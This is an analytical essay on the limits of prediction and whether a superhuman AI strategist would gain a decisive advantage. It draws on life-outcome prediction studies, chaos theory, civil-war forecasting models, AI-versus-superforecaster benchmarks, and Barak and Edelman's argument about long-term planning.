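The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everyone. A simple benchmark model did nearly as well as the winners and better than many teams. It used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

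The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, interprets the results as showing structural constraints on predicting lives. That may be right, but every team also trained its models on the same 2,121 families, and a shortage of cases would have limited them all in the same way. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues themselves warn that predictability may differ for other outcomes, data and groups of people.

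To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews in 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades the best model had got badly wrong. Charles, for example, had a predicted average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. That term he had taken his online classes in the basement, where he played video games until his mother found out. Lola did better than predicted. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, her grandparents gave her an address near a better school, and an aunt employed her mother. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police.

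A better-informed analyst could have learned about Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights before the children were nine. Nobody could have observed Charles in the basement by then, because that had not happened yet. An analyst who checked on him every month would have noticed, but would then be forecasting one month ahead instead of six years.

These explanations are less reliable because they come from people who knew how things had turned out. The family knew the child's grades, although the interviewer who asked most of the questions did not. Some children with kind neighbours must also have done badly, and a model would need an estimate of how much such neighbours usually help.

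More variables can make predictions worse. They reduce irreducible error, but they may increase learning error unless the number of cases grows too. The teams had 2,121 cases to learn from. If all 12,942 variables were answers to yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations would far outnumber the atoms in the universe. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables, a model that allowed for interactions between pairs would have 500,500 effects to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that experts know enough about the life course to choose the few variables that matter.

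### More data and larger models

Government records cover far more people than a survey does. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) draws on Danish registers that record jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital diagnoses day by day. Its model, life2vec, works much like a language model, with life events in place of words. From the records for 2008 to 2015, it predicted which middle-aged people would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than rival models that used the same data.

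Savcisens and colleagues present this as an answer to the pessimism of the Fragile Families Challenge. Squaring 0.41 gives about 0.17, which is very roughly comparable with R² and well above the 0.05 that the teams achieved for evictions and layoffs. But death is a different sort of outcome, because many people who die in middle age have already been in hospital. Some deaths gave little warning even in these records. Of the five people who died despite looking most like the model's safest group, two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Since older methods did nearly as well with the same registers, much of the accuracy probably came from the data rather than the new kind of model.

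A language model may need fewer cases because it has already been trained on text about how lives usually go. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. The model was slightly better than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, at predicting what kind of event would happen next in a person's life. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost. Its advantage was much larger when it also had to predict the person's age at the event, which it did correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

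Some of these events are easy to predict. For example, people who start military service usually finish it. The model did worst for people in their twenties, when the most events happen. When Liu and colleagues named an event further ahead and had the model predict when it would happen, the average error was more than four years.

Both studies show that better data or models can beat earlier scores, but neither measures how high the scores could go. They also predicted different outcomes from those the Fragile Families teams predicted, so we can't infer from them whether a current model could raise the 0.2 score for school grades. Running such a model on the same families would test this more directly. The shortage of cases is worse in politics, because the world has only about 200 countries and their governments rarely collapse, while a model can learn from millions of residents in Denmark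 alone.

### Cables that mattered later

The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. He argued that even this chronicler could not tell which events future historians would consider important, because their judgement will depend on things that have not happened yet.

In *Predicting History* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested this idea on 1,952,029 State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. The department's historians later chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers trained a model on the cables up to 1978 and used it to predict which 1979 cables the historians would choose.

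The historians chose 168 cables from that year. The model picked 200, including 27 that the historians had chosen. A score based on how secret and urgent the diplomats had marked each cable picked 770, including 17 that the historians had chosen. The model did better than the diplomats' markings, and about 260 times better than picking at random, but it missed 141 of the 168. Its record may be slightly better than these figures suggest, since 83 of its 173 wrong picks dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones.

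The task was much harder because important cables were rare, just as surprise attacks are rare for the analysts who warn of them. In a sample with equal numbers of important and unimportant cables, even the diplomats' markings separated the two well. Danto was evidently wrong if he meant that people can know nothing about historical importance at the time.

Part of the difficulty is specific to this task. The model gave an extremely low score to one cable about a policy against hiring gay people, which looked like routine administration in 1979 but interested later historians of gay rights. To choose it, the model would have had to predict what historians would care about as well as future events, whereas a strategist mostly needs to predict events.

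The model was also crude by today's standards. It reduced the text of each cable to a mixture of 500 topics, while a current language model could follow the argument. But a current model would be hard to test fairly on cables from 1979, because its training data probably includes what happened in 1980.

### Pinball and the cost of precision

There is reason from physics to expect limits on prediction even for a perfect analyst with excellent instruments, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger (2023) illustrates this with a simplified pinball machine in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have a radius of 2 centimetres and are at least 5 centimetres apart.

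Two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance apart, hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, so they leave at slightly different angles and the gap between them widens on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least twice the distance between the disks divided by their radius, which here is 2 × 5 ÷ 2, or 5. After 12 bounces, a gap the width of an atom grows to at least 2.4 centimetres. Someone who knew a ball's starting position only to within an atom's width could not then say whether it would hit the next disk or miss it.

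The number of bounces a player can predict is log(tolerable error ÷ starting error) ÷ log 5. If he can tolerate an error of 2 centimetres and knows the ball's starting position to a tenth of a millimetre, he can predict about three bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add about 8.6 bounces. Another millionfold improvement would add only 8.6 more, and quantum mechanics rules it out, because fixing the position more exactly makes the velocity less certain. Thinking harder would not help the player, because he already knows all the rules.

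Weather has the same problem. According to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, simulations of the atmosphere have improved steadily for forecasts a few days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages for the place and season. Heninger and Johnson infer that a machine with unlimited computing power would still face low ceilings on some predictions. (Whether that would limit its power is a separate question, since good pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board.)

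### Whether societies are chaotic

One can calculate the pinball machine's factor of 5 from the size and spacing of its disks, but nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for a country. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that traffic and markets probably involve some chaos, but notes that this is hard to prove for systems with so many interacting parts.

It describes markets instead as "anti-inductive". When traders notice a pattern in prices, they trade on it, which can make the pattern disappear. Enemies in war also react to predictions. An army that learns its opponent expects an attack at dawn can attack at noon. Predicting a pinball's path does not change it. Greater intelligence cannot make the pinball more predictable, but it might help an AI strategist outguess an opponent who is trying to surprise it.

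Individual people might be chaotic even if markets are not. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, with uncertainty growing in less than a second. AI Impacts argues that, where a brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy would stop matching it almost at once. But a soldier will probably follow his daily routine even if nobody can predict his neurons. Chaos in his neurons would affect a war only if small differences kept growing until they changed his decision, and then everyone else's. Habits, orders and laws can stop that growth. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulated riots, random behaviour by individuals often made a large crowd easier to predict.

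It seems fairer to say that societies sometimes resemble chaotic systems. Music Lab shows that early accidents can have large and lasting effects, but not that these effects grow at a steady exponential rate. Without such a rate, the pinball calculation does not apply to societies. No one knows whether a millionfold improvement in a government's intelligence would extend its political forecasts by a week or by ten years.

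Some averages are predictable even in a chaotic system. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July, but that day will very likely be warmer than it is in January. Social averages can be just as reliable. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study whose model had an R² of only about 0.34 for the sizes of individual cascades, but about 0.98 when predicted sizes were compared with average actual sizes.

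Averages are most reliable when people act independently. If each of 10,000 soldiers has an independent 10% chance of deserting, the average is 1,000 desertions, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If the soldiers instead watch each other so closely that either all of them desert or none do, a 10% chance that they all desert still gives an average of 1,000, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000.

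Heninger and Johnson describe physical systems with a similar problem. Some can settle into any of several different patterns depending on how they start, and in others even the averages change unpredictably. A superhuman analyst might find regularities in such systems that people have missed. If it could not tell whether the army would collapse, it could still correctly put the chance at 10%. But a general would need to see its forecasts for many armies to tell that 10% was right.

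## The record of computer forecasts of conflict

Researchers have used computers to forecast civil wars in most of the world's countries since the 1990s, so there are enough forecasts to check their accuracy. Since 2024, language models have also competed with the best human forecasters on questions about politics, war and the economy. Together these records give some idea of how much better than people a forecaster could be.

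### How the models work

A typical model starts with a table with one row for each country in each year. The columns contain facts such as infant mortality or the type of government, and the last one records whether a civil war broke out soon afterwards. Researchers use the earlier years to fit a formula that turns these facts into a probability of war, then test it on later years.

The best-known model came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA has funded since 1994. Goldstone and colleagues described it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). It forecasts civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead from only four variables: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination against minorities. It distinguished countries that became unstable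 from those that stayed stable with just over 80% accuracy.

Because outbreaks are rare, most of the countries that a model this accurate flags will not have one. Suppose 3 of 160 countries will see an outbreak, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those countries and 80% of the rest. It will catch two or three of the outbreaks but also raise about 31 false alarms, so only about 7% of the countries on its list will have an outbreak. Warnings of surprise attacks are hard to act on for the same reason. The list is still useful, since it would include an average of 2.4 outbreaks, compared with 0.6 for 34 countries picked at random. Some of the false alarms may also be countries where war breaks out a few years later.

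Accuracy alone is a poor measure when outbreaks are so rare. Someone who always predicted peace would be right about 157 of the 160 countries, or 98%, but would miss every outbreak.

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a coup an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. If an event happens in 3 of 160 countries, giving every country a 3-in-160 chance scores about 0.018, which looks very good but requires no knowledge of any particular country.

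The task force's model did well compared with academic models designed to explain civil wars. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), Ward, Greenhill and Bakke tested a famous model by James Fearon and David Laitin and found that it gave every outbreak in its own data a probability below 50%. That test is a little harsh, because a good model of rare events should seldom give probabilities above 50%.

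### Wars that continue and wars that begin

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a more ambitious project in 2007, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). It aimed to forecast five kinds of trouble, including rebellion and international crisis, in 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. Programs read millions of news reports to record who had done what to whom. According to O'Brien (2010), who managed the project, only one of the three competing teams met DARPA's targets, which included getting at least 80% of forecasts right.

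However, many of those forecasts were probably easy, because a country with a rebellion in March usually still has one in April. It is more useful to compare them with the forecasts of someone who assumed that nothing would change, who would also have been right most of the time.

ViEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In its first prediction competition, teams had to forecast changes in violence in Africa, so nobody could score well just by assuming existing wars would continue. Vesco and colleagues (2022) reported in *United They Stand* that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry.

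Entrants in the second competition, in 2023/24, had to estimate the probability of every possible number of deaths. An average forecast of 100 deaths could mean that about 100 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of a war that kills 10,000, and a government would prepare for these differently. The organisers compared the entries with simple benchmarks, including one that assumed each place's future months would resemble its last twelve. Beating this benchmark would show that a model had learned something beyond where the wars already were.

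New wars are the hardest to predict. A country's history of violence is an excellent guide if the country was at war recently but is little help after years of peace. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) had a program sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic and used changes in the topics to estimate the risk of war in these more peaceful countries. This improved the forecasts, but most of the alarms were still false. They calculate that acting on such forecasts could still save a great deal, because wars are so destructive.

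Mueller and Rauh got their result by having computers read text. Computers now read far better than they did then, which gives some reason to expect better forecasts from newer machines. The four facts in the task force's model change slowly. Infant mortality in a poor country is much the same in the year before a war as it was three years earlier, so a model that relies on it can identify which countries are at risk but not the year when the risk is highest.

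### Predicting the past by accident

In the 2010s, several papers claimed that modern machine learning predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, the decades-old method behind many earlier models. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked four papers that made this claim and found errors in all of them. After they corrected the errors, the machine-learning models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

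The errors were cases of leakage, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have when making a real forecast. Suppose a country's income for 2005 is missing from the data, and war broke out there in 2006. A researcher fills the gap with a program that uses the whole table, including the column for wars. Because countries about to have wars tend to be poor, the program fills in a low income. The model then predicts the war from an income estimate that was partly based on the war.

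Leakage is common in other fields too, and Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. Leakage in the civil-war papers removes some of the best evidence that cleverer methods can predict wars much better than simple ones. But all of these models were trained on a few thousand rows of yearly statistics, so the results do not show what a better method could do with better data.

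### From experts to superforecasters

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about 82,000 forecasts he collected from 284 experts over two decades. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules that projected recent trends into the future.

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers then entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year they named the most accurate 2% of their volunteers "superforecasters", and they found that most of them kept doing well. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

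Tetlock's experts were highly educated and knew their subjects, yet their forecasts left a lot of room for improvement. This counts against the view that human judgement was already close to the limit of what is predictable.

### Language models catch up

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates its "dataset questions" from databases. Epoch AI notes that one of these databases is ACLED, which records political violence. The overall scores combine questions about violence with questions about share prices, so they are only indirect evidence of how well AI systems forecast war.

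In the first results, from 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the best models' scores as about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on market questions and 0.136 when they could not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that by October 2025, on scores adjusted for question difficulty, the best model, GPT-4.5, was at 0.101 and the superforecasters were at 0.081. The public had fallen from second place to 22nd.

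A gap of 0.02 is small. A forecaster who is 89% sure of every answer and right 89% of the time scores about 0.10, while one who is 91% sure and right 91% of the time scores about 0.08.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 in early 2026 and projected that the best models would close it in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models to search for news, answer smaller questions and make forecasts, and another model to combine the forecasts. It was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

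"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test could not rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to Cassi about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so the case that they equal the superforecasters is weaker. FRI says the results suggest parity rather than superiority.

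### Old opponents and borrowed answers

FRI last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams do better. Good Judgment has an obvious interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

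Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions are too easy. One "market question" asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which someone could estimate from sports statistics. Even *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which claimed its own AI system had matched superforecasters on earlier rounds, calls ForecastBench relatively easy. Another Good Judgment article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, points out that all the benchmark's questions have yes-or-no answers. Generals often need to forecast a number or a date instead.

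The most serious objection may be that an AI system can copy the market price. The test shows entrants the current price for each market question, and that price is already a good forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August, including the median superforecaster, had reliably beaten these prices. A program that repeated the price would therefore have done about as well as the best humans.

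Prediction markets don't cover questions such as whether a particular colonel will surrender if his fuel runs out, so a strategist would rarely have a market price to copy. But many markets now include skilled human forecasters and bots, so a system that fails to beat their prices may still have skill of its own.

### The Metaculus contests

Copying is less of a problem in the contests that the forecasting website Metaculus runs between bots and its "Pros", professional forecasters with excellent records. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It also asks about events that have not happened yet, so no later information can leak. On its scale, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the Pros won.

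The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that they scored −1.25 in spring 2026, with a margin of error that included zero. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, reports a bot score of −0.26, statistically no different from zero. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did so in the summer.

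The bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026. On 5 September an AI won the summer cup, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, the Hindustan Times reports. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July article on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

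A single cup is weak evidence, though, because each cup has only about fifty questions and luck matters a lot. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover events at most about four months ahead.

The same article reports that a developer's AI turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That suggests some market prices were quite wrong. But people whose bots lost money are less likely to tell anyone, so such stories are subject to a selection effect.

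The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on political questions. In August 2026 de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future that they were now close. He used to think that forecasters needed the feel for how things tend to go that people get from life experience. He now thinks that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

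### Forecasting during a war

Past wars, like the diplomatic cables of 1979, are an unfair test of a language model whose training data includes what happened next. Telling the model to ignore that information does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, cites a study in which models told to ignore the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models trained without them. Web searches can also reveal outcomes, since old articles may have been updated later. The review therefore cautions against trusting claims of parity based on questions whose answers were already known.

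The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 was a better test, because it started after the leading models' training data ended. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. At each one, they gave models the news published up to then and asked for probabilities on questions such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They asked 42 questions in all.

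The day before the strikes, the models generally rated war as likely because of the American build-up. Their answers differed on the next question, which was whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that the build-up had gone too far for diplomacy to come first. Claude's answer was closer to what happened, but one war isn't enough to tell whether it reasoned better or was just more inclined to predict wars.

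Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors, such as signals between governments or a change of leader. The models first forecast that the fighting would be contained quickly, and forecast a longer conflict only as it went on. This roughly fits the limits reading. But many human officials have misjudged wars in the same way, so the pattern does not show that the difficulty lies in the world rather than in the forecaster.

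Even this design may not have prevented all leakage. The paper quotes an answer from Claude, supposedly given on 28 February, that discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the paper's timeline dates to 3 March. The quotation may belong to a later date, or later news may have got into the articles that the model read. The study is more useful as a record of how models reason than as a measure of their accuracy, and Li and colleagues also describe it this way.

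### What happens if we bomb?

Most of these tests measure forecasts of what will happen, but a strategist needs to know what will happen if he takes a particular action. In 1964, for example, Walt Rostow needed to know how much a bombing campaign would change the probability that North Vietnam would call off the war.

AI systems seem to be worse at such conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that FRI found a significant gap when it tested them about a year earlier. People at FRI expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

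Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose presidents order more bombing when a war is going badly. Saigon might then be more likely to fall when the United States bombs than when it doesn't, even if the bombing helps. A forecaster could get both probabilities right, but a president who took the difference between them as the effect of bombing would be wrong. To find the effect, the forecaster must compare cases with and without bombing in which the war was going equally badly beforehand.

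An AI could in principle make thousands of such comparisons. Human superforecasters can take a week and charge more than $10,000 for a forecast, while one AI company takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars. But forecasts of causes are hard to check, because nobody can observe the same war with and without the bombing. FRI is therefore trying the idea in Freeciv, a computer game about building empires, where researchers can reload a saved game and change one decision. Success there would be encouraging, but the game doesn't include people who hide their political preferences, as they do in real conflicts.

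Long-range forecasts are also largely untested. Competent AI forecasters have existed for only a year or two, so nobody can know yet how well they predict events five years away. Wars can last much longer than that, as the United States' twenty years in Afghanistan show.

### Parity or a ceiling

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In the same passage, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that such events have a high irreducible error (error that no better model could remove) and that human performance is already close to that limit.

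Nothing in 2026 refutes this prediction. The bots have matched a team of Pros, which is consistent with it. The results that come closest to contradicting it are on ForecastBench's dataset questions. FRI said in July that many systems probably outperform superforecasters on these questions, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. But these questions depend largely on looking up data and working out base rates, and only some concern politics or war.

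Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also hard to refute if the human forecasters can use AI. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from an older language model made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A team that consulted the best AI forecaster could always match it by copying its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor presumably said "simple" tools to exclude this, but as forecasters come to use AI for most of their research, there may be few unassisted teams left to compare with AI.

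Parity is not good evidence of a ceiling either, because any system that starts below the best humans and ends far above them must match them at some point, as chess computers did in the 1990s. The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer could mean that progress was slowing near the human level, but there were too few questions to rule out steady improvement.

The Brier score alone cannot settle this, because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Suppose the most anyone could know about each question is that one answer has a 91% chance of being right. Even a perfect forecaster would then average about 0.08, which is what the superforecasters scored in 2025. If the most anyone could know were 97%, a perfect forecaster would average about 0.03, and the superforecasters would be far from the limit.

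Differences between the Pros' and the bots' forecasts suggest that neither side has reached the limit. Two forecasters who made the best possible use of the same information would give the same probabilities. But the Pros did better on most questions in spring, and the bots won some of the others by large margins. At least one side, and probably both, therefore missed something it could have known. How much they missed cannot be determined from these differences, and it could be small.

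Alexander expects the answer within one or two years. If AI forecasters keep improving at their past rate, they should be clearly better than the best humans by mid-2027. If they level off instead, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much more plausible. A system could become far better than any human at predicting interest rates and still fail to predict the next civil war, so the most informative questions will be those about places where fighting has not yet begun and that have no market price to copy.

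## Whether unpredictability limits the stronger strategist

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the best possible forecaster could predict wars only slightly better than people do, a superhuman strategist might still have a large advantage, because good strategy may depend mostly on something other than long-range prediction. Anyone who takes the defeats as evidence of limits therefore also needs to show that superior intelligence brings little power when nobody can predict the outcome. Barak and Edelman argue for this in some detail.

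### Planning far ahead

They divide goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Making a company as valuable as possible over ten years is a long-term goal because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. They accept that AI will far outperform people in many fields and that some AI may have long-term goals. But they doubt that such an AI would beat people who make the long-term decisions themselves and use short-term AI for everything else.

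Their main reason is that extra skill at prediction helps less the further ahead one looks, as in weather forecasting. They expect the same in politics and business, because so many people, each hard to predict, affect one another. An AI planning a decade ahead would then be guessing about as much as its human opponents.

They also think such a planner would be hard to train. An AI that gets a reward only after a long series of actions learns nothing from attempts that fail before the end. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI will complete 50 actions about once in 200 attempts. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in a war.

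Barak and Edelman say their claims are more likely true than false, and they are more confident that people underrate the ideas. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. This objection sets too high a standard for an argument about what is likely, but it is a fair reply to anyone who treats the argument as a guarantee.

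### Swedish doctors and chief executives

Barak and Edelman support their view with Swedish data from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The Swedish military tested nearly all young men at about 18 and gave each a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Psychologists interviewed those who scored 5 or more and rated their leadership on the same scale, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

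| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| CEOs, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| CEOs, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |

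Barak and Edelman observe that the people who make long-term decisions score lower than doctors and lawyers, although most of them earn more. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to running companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

AI Impacts objects that this confuses how much skill a decision requires with how much a little more intelligence helps. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic situation can be very difficult, so long-term decisions may require as much skill as short-term ones, even though a little more intelligence helps less with them. The Swedish pattern could also arise if companies have to trade intelligence against other qualities. A board might choose the more charismatic of two candidates even though intelligence would also help.

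The leadership scores, which Barak and Edelman's version of the table leaves out, fit this explanation. The CEOs of the largest companies score highest and the economists nearly lowest. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) likewise found that Swedish CEOs differ from other skilled professionals most in their noncognitive abilities. Medical schools also select students largely by grades, while running a company doesn't require passing an exam.

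Other parts of the data count against Barak and Edelman. CEOs' cognitive scores rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, although the head of a large company presumably plans further ahead and for more people. Adams and colleagues also found that CEOs' pay rose almost in a straight line with their cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, with no obvious levelling off at the top. But the correlations were fairly low, and pay is a poor measure of how good someone's decisions are.

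The Swedish figures therefore neither strengthen nor weaken the argument much, because they compare people with other people and the claim about weather and politics does not depend on them.

### Correcting instead of predicting

A person can balance a broom on his palm without being able to predict which way it would fall if he kept his hand still, because he watches it tip and moves his hand to correct it. Whether a strategist needs long-range forecasts depends on how often he can likewise observe what is happening and adjust.

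Suppose a province can drift from what a governor wants. Each week, any deviation doubles and random events add at most 1 more. Starting from zero, the deviation could reach 1,023 after ten weeks, so a ten-week forecast is almost useless. But if the governor sees and cancels the deviation every week, it never exceeds 1. If he can correct it only every four weeks, it can reach 15. Frequent correction helps him far more than a better ten-week forecast would.

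In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2018) studied a more realistic version in which each correction causes a loss. Their decision-maker also loses more the further her choice is from the best one for current conditions. The loss from a correction grows with the square of its size, so moving four units at once loses her four times as much as moving one unit in each of four periods. This should make early warning valuable. Every period she receives new forecasts of all future periods.

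They then calculated how she would divide a fixed amount of forecasting precision between near and distant periods. She put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. Even when changes were very expensive, she put almost none into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, because later short-range forecasts could correct the errors in earlier long-range ones.

This weakens the argument that unpredictability would make an AI strategist powerless. An AI could pursue a distant goal through a series of short-range forecasts and corrections, and Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to be best at short-range work. But in their scenario, human leaders have short-range AI too. If its forecasts are equally good, the AI planner's only advantage may be speed, for instance because people have to meet before they approve each correction.

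A "period" in this model is the time between one forecast and the next. Four periods are four days for an army that gets new reports every day, but four years for a government that learns once a year whether villagers trust its courts. Forecasts four years ahead are probably poor.

A strategist can also choose plans that do not depend on knowing the future. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack in the north, centre or south. Putting every unit in the north is worth 10 if the attack comes there and 0 otherwise, or 3.3 on average. Keeping a mobile reserve is worth 6 wherever the attack comes. Unpredictability still does harm, because a perfect forecast would raise the value from 6 to 10. But even without a forecast, a clever strategist can do better than a rival who never thinks of the reserve. Sometimes, though, no such plan exists, or the strategist has too few troops for it.

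### A small edge, repeated

Even when neither opponent can predict events well, one can still predict them better than the other. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each of many small, independent engagements, it has about an 82% chance of winning more than half of 100 and is almost certain to win more than half of 1,000. It does not need to predict the outcome of any particular engagement. AI Impacts makes a similar point against Barak and Edelman, whose argument suggests that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

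However, the engagements together have to achieve what the strategist wants. The Americans won most of the large battles in Vietnam, but those victories did not make Saigon's government popular. A side also needs to survive its losses, because one disaster can end a war before a small edge has had time to matter.

### Matching pennies

Unlike the weather, an enemy often tries to be unpredictable. The simplest model of this is the game matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ.

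Suppose a convoy takes either the north or the south road each day, and guerrillas can mine only one of them. If the driver decides by tossing a fair coin, the guerrillas will mine the road he takes half the time, however intelligent they are. But if he takes the north road 60% of the time, they can choose correctly 60% of the time by mining it every day.

He can use the two roads equally often and still be predictable. If he switches roads on 60% of days, he will use each about half the time, but guerrillas who always mine the road he did not use yesterday will again be right 60% of the time.

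People tend to make this second mistake. When asked by psychologists to invent a random series of coin tosses, people usually switch between heads and tails too often. Professional tennis players do better. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) that servers won about as often when serving to the left as to the right, as they should according to game theory, but still switched sides too often.

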